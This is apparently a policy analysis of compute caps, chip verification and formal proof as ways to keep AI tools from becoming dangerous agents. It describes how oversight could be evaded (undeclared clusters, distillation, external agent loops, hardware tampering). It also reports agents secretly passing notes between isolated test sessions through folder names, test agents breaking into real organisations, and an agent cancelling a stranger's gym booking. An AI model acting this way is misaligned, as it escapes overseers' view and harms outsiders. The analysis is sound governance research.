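Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute's plans in 2012. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its Technical Governance Team has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would check the code and allow only methods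 on an approved list. Models that predate the agreement could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these figures with those of two other proposals, *A Narrow Path* and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

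| Proposal | Oversight begins | Training cap | Operating cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100s | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of older models | None |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | No figure | 10^25 FLOP | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

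MIRI's training cap and Aguirre's differ by a factor of a thousand because they have different purposes. Scher and colleagues set MIRI's cap at a level where they expect current methods to pose no danger, with a margin for better methods. Aguirre set his above the compute used to train any model by early 2025, mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a cap is unlikely to stop a dangerously powerful AGI unless the cap is quite low, and he leaves that problem to liability and licensing.

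Developers have already exceeded the lower cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Leading companies rarely publish such figures, but outsiders estimate that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took around 5 × 10^26. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites average growth in training compute of 4.1 times a year for notable models. At that rate, the largest runs would have passed 10^27 early in 2026. If they did, a cap at Aguirre's starting figure would now prohibit models that companies already sell.

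No government has adopted a hard cap. Existing laws use computation to decide which developers have extra duties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, calls this an "initial filter". The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier models sets it at 10^26. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report very large training runs, but the government later rescinded it. European guidelines also cover people who modify someone else's model, but generally treat them as the provider of a new model only if the change takes more than a third of the original training computation. Few conversions of a tool into an agent would come close to that. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their proposed treaty did not exist, and suggested building up to it in stages.

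### Conversion falls below the caps

A prompt or scaffold adds no training computation, and the fine-tuning run estimated earlier takes only 6 × 10^19 FLOP. The next table compares these with heavier retraining. The figure for R1 assumes that DeepSeek's processors sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a rate that is probably too high for reinforcement learning.

| Conversion | Training FLOP | MIRI's limit for older models | Aguirre's cap |
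|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt or scaffold | 0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 6 × 10^19 | Allowed without monitoring | Allowed |
| DeepSeek's retraining of V3 into R1 | Up to 2 × 10^23 | Near or above the limit | Allowed |
| Reinforcement learning at 5% of the total for a 10^25 FLOP model | 5 × 10^23 | Prohibited | Allowed |

The last column assumes that the original model is well below the cap. Even a developer that had used 99 per cent of its allowance would have 10^25 FLOP left, far more than any of these conversions takes.

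A small company that fine-tunes a large open-weight model would formally have to report it under Aguirre's accounting, because the compute total includes the original training. But his hardware oversight begins at clusters of about 1,000 chips, and fine-tuning needs far fewer, so the regulator would have to rely on the company to report itself.

MIRI's separate limit on further training is more useful for preventing a tool AI from being turned into an agent. Scher and colleagues included it because the weights of many large models are already public, and they think governments could prevent large modifications to those models even though nobody can stop people from running them. The limit would rule out reinforcement learning at the scale leading agents appear to need, but it would still allow methods that use little compute. A small fine-tuning run uses 1/170 of the compute at which monitoring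 starts, and the draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models expressly excludes prompting. Some evasion would also be possible, since an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days.

A cap therefore works mainly by limiting the capability of the models that people can turn into agents. Under MIRI's cap, someone could still put a newly trained predictor in a loop within an afternoon, but the resulting agent would be built on a fairly weak model. That protection would hold even if no one could rely on the developer's assurances that the model would remain a tool. The cap would also limit people who want a better adviser to the same weak model.

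Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to halt AI development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would also have to control how people use it. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A later cap would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

### What the operating cap allows

Aguirre's second cap limits how fast a system runs, which seems more relevant to agents. But the number is very large. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so at full efficiency the cap allows

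```
10^20 / (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^8 tokens per second
5 × 10^8 / 50       = 10^7 copies
```

That is ten million copies, each writing 50 tokens a second, which is much faster than a person types. Real systems lose much of their capacity to moving data around, but at 20 per cent efficiency there would still be two million copies. The same calculation gives the following for the other limits:

| Limit | FLOP/s | Copies at full efficiency |
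|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's cap | 10^20 | 10 million |
| *A Narrow Path*'s cap | 10^19 | 1 million |
| Aguirre's reporting level | 10^18 | 100,000 |
| MIRI's largest undeclared cluster | 1.6 × 10^16 | 1,600 |
| A single copy | 10^13 | 1 |

One copy of the model needs about a hundredth of an H100's computing speed. A good gaming computer can exceed that, although it might not have enough memory for the model. A speed cap low enough to prevent a single agent would therefore have to cover home computers. It would also stop people from using the model as a tool, because generating a token takes the same amount of computation whether a person reads it or a program executes it.

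At its proposed level, the cap would limit very large populations of agents. It could stop a company from running a billion copies as one system, which is relevant to Aguirre's worry about a runaway. It would not stop one agent from emptying a company's bank account, or a thousand agents from attacking a power grid.

The compute cap may not prevent runaway AI self-improvement. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and the cap would allow 2,000 AI copies for each of them. If those copies could do AI research, they might find ways to make the next model stronger without more hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if such a feedback loop is possible, with each model improving the next, hardware limits would not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.

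Aguirre's accounting does treat a loop differently from a tool in one respect. An output's total includes the computation behind earlier AI outputs that fed into it, traced back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. The total for an agent that keeps reading its own record therefore grows, while a tool's total returns to its training compute each time the user rewrites the question. This gives a measure of human involvement, but the amounts are far too small to matter. A single agent running without a break for a year would add about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and would need roughly three million years to reach the cap.

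### What the chips could verify

Aguirre wants to enforce the caps through the chips themselves. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages, and a "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, could grant or withhold permission to use the chip. *Keep the Future Human* describes several measures of this kind, most of which could distinguish a large computation from a small one but not an agent from a tool.

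A location check times a chip's reply to a message. The governor sends the message, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the delay sets a maximum distance, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply after two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, and several stations can narrow down its position. The governor could then shut off a chip smuggled abroad. But the governor can't tell from location whether a chip is running an agent or answering questions, because both kinds of chip may be in the same rack.

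With approved connections, each chip has a built-in list of the chips it may communicate with and blocks all others. This limits the size of a cluster. It can also separate training from ordinary use, because training a large model currently requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does. But an agent's loop requires almost no extra data exchange between chips, and its commands leave the data centre as text, just like answers to a customer's questions.

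Metered use gives a chip's owner permission for a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip stops until the governor renews the permission. A meter can't identify an agent, since a busy translation service may use more tokens than an agent breaking into a bank. But if investigators discovered a harmful agent by other means, the governor could stop the chips it runs on. That would restore some of the control that developers lose when they release a model's weights, though not over someone who runs the model on a gaming computer without a metered chip.

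Attested training is the most useful of these measures for tool AI. The hardware produces a cryptographic proof that a model was trained with specific code, data and amount of computation. A developer could use it to show that a predictor had received no reinforcement learning and no agent transcripts, which would help a government that wanted to exempt predictors from a cap. But the proof covers only how the weights were trained, not whether someone later runs the model in a loop that makes it an agent.

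Inspectors would usually have to read a model's inputs and outputs to recognise an agent. MIRI's agreement would let them rerun a sample of declared work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. An agent's prompts would probably contain a goal and a long record of commands and results. Reading them would also expose customers' private business, whereas Aguirre says one advantage of his scheme is that overseers would need no access to data or models. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

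The two proposals also disagree about how soon the hardware could do this. Aguirre believes current chips already have the features needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues think owners could bypass them, so they want inspectors on site at first. They cite an estimate of two to five years for chips that could resist a competent government trying to cheat.

### How long a cap holds

A fixed cap gets weaker as developers learn to do more with the same computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C today will take C / g^t after t years. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The upper end comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which gives a range of 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025 and attributes the figure of 3 to Ho and colleagues,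 who studied pre-training from 2012 to 2023.

The table starts with a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today and includes 6 as an intermediate rate. The last column uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP.

| Yearly reduction | Reduction after three years | FLOP then needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^25 | 74 years |
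| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^24 | 9 years |
| 16 times | 4,096 times | 2.4 × 10^23 | 6 months |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 days |

At the slowest rate, reproducing today's model in three years would still take a large data centre. At the fastest rate, a small company could do it in half a week on chips it didn't have to declare. In both cases, a developer that kept using the full 10^27 FLOP would by then have trained a much more capable model without breaking the cap.

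The high estimates need particular caution. MIRI's post measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how much less compute later developers need to match an existing capability, and it includes post-training. A LessWrong commenter on the post thought yearly reductions of 16 to 26 times were plausible or slightly high for the compute needed to reach a benchmark score, but that they overstated the improvement in algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute and found yearly reductions from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but it describes this method as quite unreliable.

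*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) may have the most relevant estimate for agents, because it uses METR's time horizons. The estimate is a factor of about 3.5 a year, including post-training, but the paper infers the effect of compute from only two model families.

There is also some evidence that a cap would slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 could come from two changes, the move to the transformer (the network design behind current language models) and a better balance between model size and data. Both help large models more than small ones. If so, freezing the size of training runs would also remove some of the apparent gains in efficiency, and small clusters would catch up more slowly than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better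 data, rather than better algorithms, may explain most of the improvement. Some of that data comes from larger models, which a cap would restrict.

Run-time reasoning is another way around a training cap. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^17 FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning. A hundred such attempts at the same problem still take less computation than the small fine-tuning run. Repeated attempts raised SciMaster's exam score most, and they involved no training. Aguirre includes run-time computation in his total, but amounts like these are negligible beside 10^27. Scher and colleagues say that a method that used run-time computation or fine-tuning much more effectively could seriously undermine their agreement, perhaps with little warning.

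Distillation makes compute caps hard to enforce. A company that used false accounts to collect training examples from a larger model would be unlikely to declare that model's training, and an inspector would see only a modest training run.

Cheaper chips let more people afford to run the operations a model needs, even though the number of operations stays the same. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of a given level of computing performance fell by about 30 per cent a year, which would bring it to about a third of its starting level after three years. Combined with the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, that three-year fall would cut the cost of reproducing a model by a factor of nearly 80. He admits that a cap would gradually apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and possibly to single processors eventually.

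### Lowering the cap and finding the chips

Defenders answer that governments can adjust a cap. Aguirre's international agency could lower it as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers could prove that larger systems were safe. Under MIRI's agreement, the director of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

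To keep up with even the slowest estimate, Aguirre's agency would have to cut its cap by two-thirds every year. After three years, the cap would be close to the current reporting threshold. If the rate were 60-fold a year, the agency would have to halve the cap every two months. Each cut would also be harder to agree on than the last. Because Aguirre's cap applies to all the computation behind an output, including training, a lower cap would prohibit companies from running models they had trained legally, and they would lobby hard against it.

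A low cap is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about three years to reach 10^27 FLOP but only 28 hours to reach 10^24. Aguirre's higher cap is therefore much easier to verify from outside, while verifying MIRI's requires knowing where nearly all the chips are.

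That may be feasible for new chips. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all of the processors, and three firms make the specialised memory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this concentration to last for some years, and think that tracking chips from the factory would work even with a low cap. Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Even if investigators could trace most of the rest, as Koopmanschap and Barten suppose, around a million would still be unaccounted for.

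Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more efficient training, since otherwise "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous". Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work and protect whistleblowers. These restrictions address the main reason compute caps weaken over time, but they are far more intrusive than counting chips, and they would have to cover research that needs little more than a few people and a modest cluster.

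Aguirre's other defence is that a temporary cap still gains valuable time. How much time depends on how low the cap is. Suppose that a dangerous capability would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, and that the largest training runs now use 10^27 FLOP and would keep growing by a factor of 4.1 each year without a cap. The table shows how long it would be before a developer that obeyed the cap could reach the capability.

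| Yearly reduction | No cap | Cap of 10^27 FLOP | Cap of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11 months | 2.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 9 months | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 16 times | 7 months | 10 months | 3.3 years |
| 60 times | 5 months | 7 months | 2.2 years |

These figures leave out cheating, run-time reasoning and further training of existing models, which would all shorten the delay. They also leave out any slowing of research, which would lengthen it. On these figures, Aguirre's cap would delay things by only about 14 months at the slowest rate and two months at the fastest, less than the two to five years that tamper-resistant chips might take to develop. MIRI's cap would probably last long enough, but only if governments agreed to stop the training of models of a size that many companies had already passed by 2025.

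## What formal proof could guarantee

Aguirre's other technical safeguard would require developers of the most capable systems to guarantee that people can control them. *Keep the Future Human* defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that number. Aguirre hopes that formal proofs can supply the reason, for instance by showing that a person can always shut a system down. A proof stays true, whereas a cap on computation restricts AI less as developers find methods that need less computation. He says formal proof is possible now for short programs and simple properties, and that AI could extend it to scaffolds and even to AI systems themselves.

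### Proving a small program correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input. Suppose an agent orders supplies for a shop, and the owner wants it to spend no more than £500 in total. Every order passes through a function that receives the amount of the new order and the total spent so far, in whole pounds:

```
approve(amount, spent):
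    if amount < 0 or spent + amount > 500: return 0
    return amount
```

The total starts at 0. If it is between 0 and 500 before an order, the function either returns 0, which leaves the total unchanged, or returns an amount that isn't negative and brings the total to at most 500. The total is therefore still between 0 and 500 after the order, and the same reasoning applies to every later order. This argument covers all possible orders, while testing could try only some of them.

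The function can still fail on a real computer. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, and on many machines a sum above 2,147,483,647 wraps round to a negative number. If the agent has spent £1 and then orders £2,147,483,647 worth of paper, the sum comes out as −2,147,483,648. That is below 500, so the function approves the order. The proof contained no error, but it assumed ordinary arithmetic. (Comparing the amount with 500 − spent avoids the problem.)

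With ordinary software, engineers can at least describe the machine exactly and prove the program correct for that machine. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that AI systems, especially robots, operate in surroundings their designers know only partly.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a simple program can check any one of them step by step. A checker for MetaMath, a large library of formal proofs, takes only 300 lines of code. Users can therefore rely on a proof even if a hostile AI wrote it, as long as they trust the checker, the assumptions and the statement that the proof establishes.

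### Hardware that refuses unproved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base their proposal on this difference between finding and checking. They start from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. In this scheme, a program comes with a proof that it will satisfy a specification, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

Tegmark and Omohundro would build the check into hardware. A "provably compliant" processor would run only code whose proof it had checked, and drones, laboratory machines and chip factories would work the same way. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the terrorists would have to get past all of these checks: the design software would release nothing without a proof of safety, data centres would not run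 uncertified AI programs, the DNA synthesiser would not start and the drones would not take off.

AI systems would write most of the code and the proofs, but not the proof-checker. People would decide on the specifications, with AI helping them avoid gaps. Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to discover useful methods but think the finished programs will mostly be conventional code, because networks are too messy to verify.

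They also argue that nothing else can guarantee control over a superintelligent AI. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated, and a capable attacker may find out how. This is right in principle, but the shortest proof of a true property may be far too long for anyone to find, so a developer who has failed to find one still doesn't know whether the system is flawed.

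### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The spending limit concerns numbers inside a computer, but most serious harms happen outside it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro, proposes a three-part design to deal with this. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

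One of their examples is managing a data centre. The world model covers the customers, the available resources and the secured hardware. The specification requires the AI to share out computing power as agreed, resist break-ins and obey the law, including any compute caps.

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide. The grades for world models range from having no model, through a black-box simulator, to a model verified against the laws of physics. Verifiers have eleven levels. Only the top three give strong guarantees, and ordinary safety testing falls well below them.

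The guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model, which add up over a long task as an agent's mistakes do. If the model is wrong with probability at most one in 10,000 at each step, a proof based on it guarantees at least a 90 per cent chance that the system will meet its specification in practice over 1,000 steps, but only 37 per cent over 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. They would also monitor it in use and switch to a trusted backup if events contradicted the world model.

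Unlike tool AI, this proposal lets the system act, provided that the verifier approves its outputs first. It doesn't matter how the AI was built or whether it began as a tool. But every action has to pass through the verifier, and someone who converts a tool into an agent can leave the verifier out.

### A proved function in an unproved loop

Whether a proof can prevent conversion depends on what it is about.

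| Subject of the proof | Example | Would it block conversion? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It keeps no memory between questions | No, because another program can keep the memory |
| Scaffold | It stops when the owner presses a button | No, because anyone with access to the model can write another scaffold |
| Machine | It runs the model only inside approved programs | Partly, if the model can't run on other machines |

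A very small question-answerer is enough to show the problem with proofs about the model. It finds the number halfway between two others:

```
f(low, high) = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
```

It is easy to prove that f keeps no memory, always gives the same answer to the same question, and never gives an answer outside the range between the two numbers in the question.

Now suppose that a badly designed safe has a code between 0 and 9999 and shows whether a wrong code is too high or too low. A second program asks f for the halfway number, tries it on the safe, stores the narrower range and asks again. If the code is 6172, this happens:

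| Attempt | Question | Answer | Safe's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f(0, 9999) | 4999 | Too low |
| 2 | f(5000, 9999) | 7499 | Too high |
| 3 | f(5000, 7498) | 6249 | Too high |
| 12 | f(6171, 6173) | 6172 | Opens |

Together, the two programs can open any safe of this kind in at most 14 attempts. They pursue a goal, respond to results and keep a record, although nothing in f refers to a safe. Every theorem about f is still true, and would be equally true if the second program used f to look up a name in an alphabetical list.

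Replacing f with a powerful question-answerer would make the agent far more capable without changing the logic. The same limit applies to Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety argument for LawZero's predictor.

To rule out the agent, a theorem would have to cover the programs that call f:

```
For every program g in G, g and f together stay within the limits.
```

G is the set of programs that may call f. If G includes every possible program, the theorem is false, because some programs do harm without using f. Something other than f therefore has to control which programs belong to G and what they can do.

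OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026 with agents that were supposed to work independently in separate test sessions. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount that the agents found they could leave notes for one another in a shared software-installation service. After OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the notes, the agents began writing messages in folder names. Nobody had formally proved anything about these sessions, but a correct proof that each one started with an empty memory could still have missed the shared record. Lu and Bengio therefore treat the boundary of a safety assessment as relative. An assessment may cover a model alone or a model with its scaffold, and either can become part of a larger system that needs its own assessment.

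### Controlling the programs that call the model

Compliant hardware could restrict G. For example, a chip might run a model only inside one approved chat program. Engineers would first prove that the program erases its record after each answer and accepts no more than 50 questions a day. The proof seems achievable because both properties are precise and the program could be short. With such a chip, a host's limits on memory and speed would apply even on a customer's own hardware.

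The approved program would still have to show its answers to the customer, so a second program on an ordinary laptop could run the loop by copying each answer from the screen and typing in the next question. The 50-question limit would only slow this agent down.

Closing this gap would require controlling ordinary computers too, or ensuring that a person asked each question. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proofs of humanness to keep armies of bots out of the media. Such a proof might show that a person pressed a key, but not that they had thought about the command they were passing on.

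The chip's restriction also depends on keeping the weights off other machines. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could read them, but this would rule out an open-weight release.

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal is more useful against conversion when it protects the things an agent might act on. Lu and Bengio describe a man in Australia who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up a gym's waiting list. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a place, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. It is easy to write a formal rule that only the holder of a place or the gym's staff may cancel it. A booking system that provably enforced this rule would have refused the cancellation, whether it came from an agent or a person following a tool's advice. The guarantee would therefore hold even after someone turned a tool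 into an agent, but it would cover only the harms that somebody thought to specify.

### Defining harm and agency

A rule about gym bookings is simple to formalise, but there is no agreed formal definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it appears impossible to state the difference between right and wrong formally without listing every case, and compared this to the difficulty of writing laws without loopholes. They also warned that an AI with enough computing power for planning could amplify a small ambiguity in its safety instructions. A proof that a system meets its specification gives no protection if the specification contains such an ambiguity.

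Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is a serious difficulty. Developers can often find something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but it may stop being a reliable sign of harm once an AI optimises for it. Suppose a chatbot's specification requires that no more than one user in a thousand report feeling worse after a conversation. The chatbot could meet it by discouraging users from reporting.

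Agency is just as hard to define for this purpose. A rule against programs that repeatedly call a model and store its answers would prohibit agents, but it would also prohibit a spreadsheet that translates a list of product names. An exemption for programs that never act on the answers would need a definition of acting. Sending an email presumably counts, but saving a file is less clear, since another program could read the file and carry out instructions in it.

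One reply is to prove narrower properties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, and that an AI chip works only in permitted places. Developers could also use strict specifications, which forbid some harmless actions in order to exclude the harmful ones. AI could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict.

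Dalrymple's group add that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, so theirs is not the only one to face this difficulty. Tool AI faces it too. The restriction "this program only displays text" is easy to specify and often easy to prove, but a loop outside the program can get around it.

### Proofs about the physical world

Another objection is that nobody can prove a world model matches the world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible. He points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are reliable under the conditions in which AI systems operate.

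They regard missing facts as a separate problem. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on details of human cells that nobody can work out from physics alone. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also says that verifiable models of an AI's effects are hard to build. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would design devices and prove them safe, and acknowledges that any such proof would depend on a world model.

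People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple's group suggest listing a range of things a person might do and proving that the system is safe whichever one they do. To cover conversion into an agent, the range would have to include running the system in a loop with harmful goals. A useful adviser could hardly be proved safe in that case, because somebody can nearly always find a harmful use for good advice.

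The group also argue that an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans could only exist in a fairly predictable world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This does not fully answer the objection, because the AI's own model might be accurate but hidden in weights that nobody can read. The verifier also has to account for every route, while a plan can succeed if the AI predicts one route correctly.

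Their other reply is more convincing. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down where other people can challenge them. Lu and Bengio describe tests of Anthropic's models in which the instructions stated that the agents had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected. The agents broke into three real organisations. A proof based on a world model with the same false statement could have been valid but useless. However, an inspector could have read the statement and checked the connection.

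### Networks too large to verify

In many neural networks, each unit passes on its input if positive and outputs zero otherwise. An exact proof about the whole network may have to consider both possibilities for every unit, which gives up to 2^n combinations for n units, or more than 10^15 for fifty units.

Faster methods calculate the range of values that each unit can take, but they lose information. If a and b are both equal to x, which lies between 0 and 1, then a − b is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges gives a range of −1 to 1. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything useful. More precise methods keep track of some of the links between units, but they need more computation.

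Tegmark and Omohundro agree that large networks are poor candidates for proof. They want researchers to extract the methods that networks learn and rewrite them as conventional code. In their view, networks are valuable because they learn well, and once training has found a good method, conventional code could run it just as efficiently. They concede that an AI may need to reach human level before it can write out all its own knowledge as code, which some researchers would consider too late. They propose instead that a different AI study the network from outside.

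Dalrymple and colleagues would mostly leave the network unverified and check what it produces, which can be far easier. *On Controllability of AI* suggests that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is probably impossible. Checking outputs can avoid this difficulty. For the shop's spending limit, the proof covers only a two-line function, not the agent placing the orders. The method suits payments, computer code and control settings better than advice, which usually has no formal standard to meet.

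### Attackers with their own hardware

None of this restrains someone who has the weights and a computer without the required checks. Tegmark and Omohundro recognized this danger in 2023, citing a Meta model whose weights leaked within a week of Meta sharing it with researchers, and "Chaos-GPT", an open-source system modified to pursue the goal of destroying humanity. They conclude that a global standard must require all sufficiently powerful hardware to check proofs. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Provably safe AI* defends this requirement, arguing that without such checks, or something equivalent, malicious AI would still have dangerous routes to exploit.

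The standard would have to cover the millions of AI chips that companies already own, and even good gaming computers. Replacing them all would take years, even if every government agreed.

Owners could also attack compliant hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want devices to erase their secret keys when they detect tampering, but they list as an unsolved problem how to prove that a device would detect every physically possible attack. Vandals could also easily disable such a device by tampering with it. These weaknesses matter less in a guarded data centre than in an attacker's own building, where the attacker can break one chip after another until a method works.

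### Results by late 2026

The best-known verified system is still seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers proved that its roughly 9,000 lines of code match a formal specification, which gives strong protection against crashes and unsafe operations. The original proof took about 20 person-years. About a decade ago, HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, used similar methods to show that verified software could be much harder to hack.

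AI has made writing code much faster. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs by itself, work that might take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. She says people's ability to verify software has not kept pace.

Progress in AI-written proofs may help close that gap. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, an OpenAI system proved 56.5 per cent of MetaMath theorems in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. People had already stated and proved these theorems, so these results are weak evidence of how well AI could verify a new program whose specification may be wrong.

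Verification has mainly succeeded on small neural networks and on narrow properties, such as keeping a controlled machine within a safe region. A promising method is to train a second network to produce a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easier to check. Suppose a controller halves the distance x between a machine and its target at every step. The function V = x² then falls to a quarter of its previous value each time, which proves that the machine approaches the target. For complicated systems, AI can search for a suitable V and a small, trusted program can check it. This method could make some agents safer, but it wouldn't show that a language model's advice is harmless.

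The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has made one of the largest attempts to apply these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, who was lead author on the 2024 paper with Joar Skalse. ARIA originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI agents. The agency hoped to provide numerical safety guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

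In November 2025, the programme dropped its plan to pay a team £18 million to develop the machine learning for this. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's money. He also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would have won. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools that let AI systems write proofs and let people inspect them.

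The revised programme thesis, which Ammann published as programme director in May 2026, also gives up much of the original political aim. ARIA had hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, and the programme focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The firewall would help protect these systems from agents, including converted tools, but wouldn't stop anyone from building such agents.

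The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over more of the proving. ARIA is therefore also paying for research into how people can write and audit these, and how the public can have a say in which risks are acceptable.
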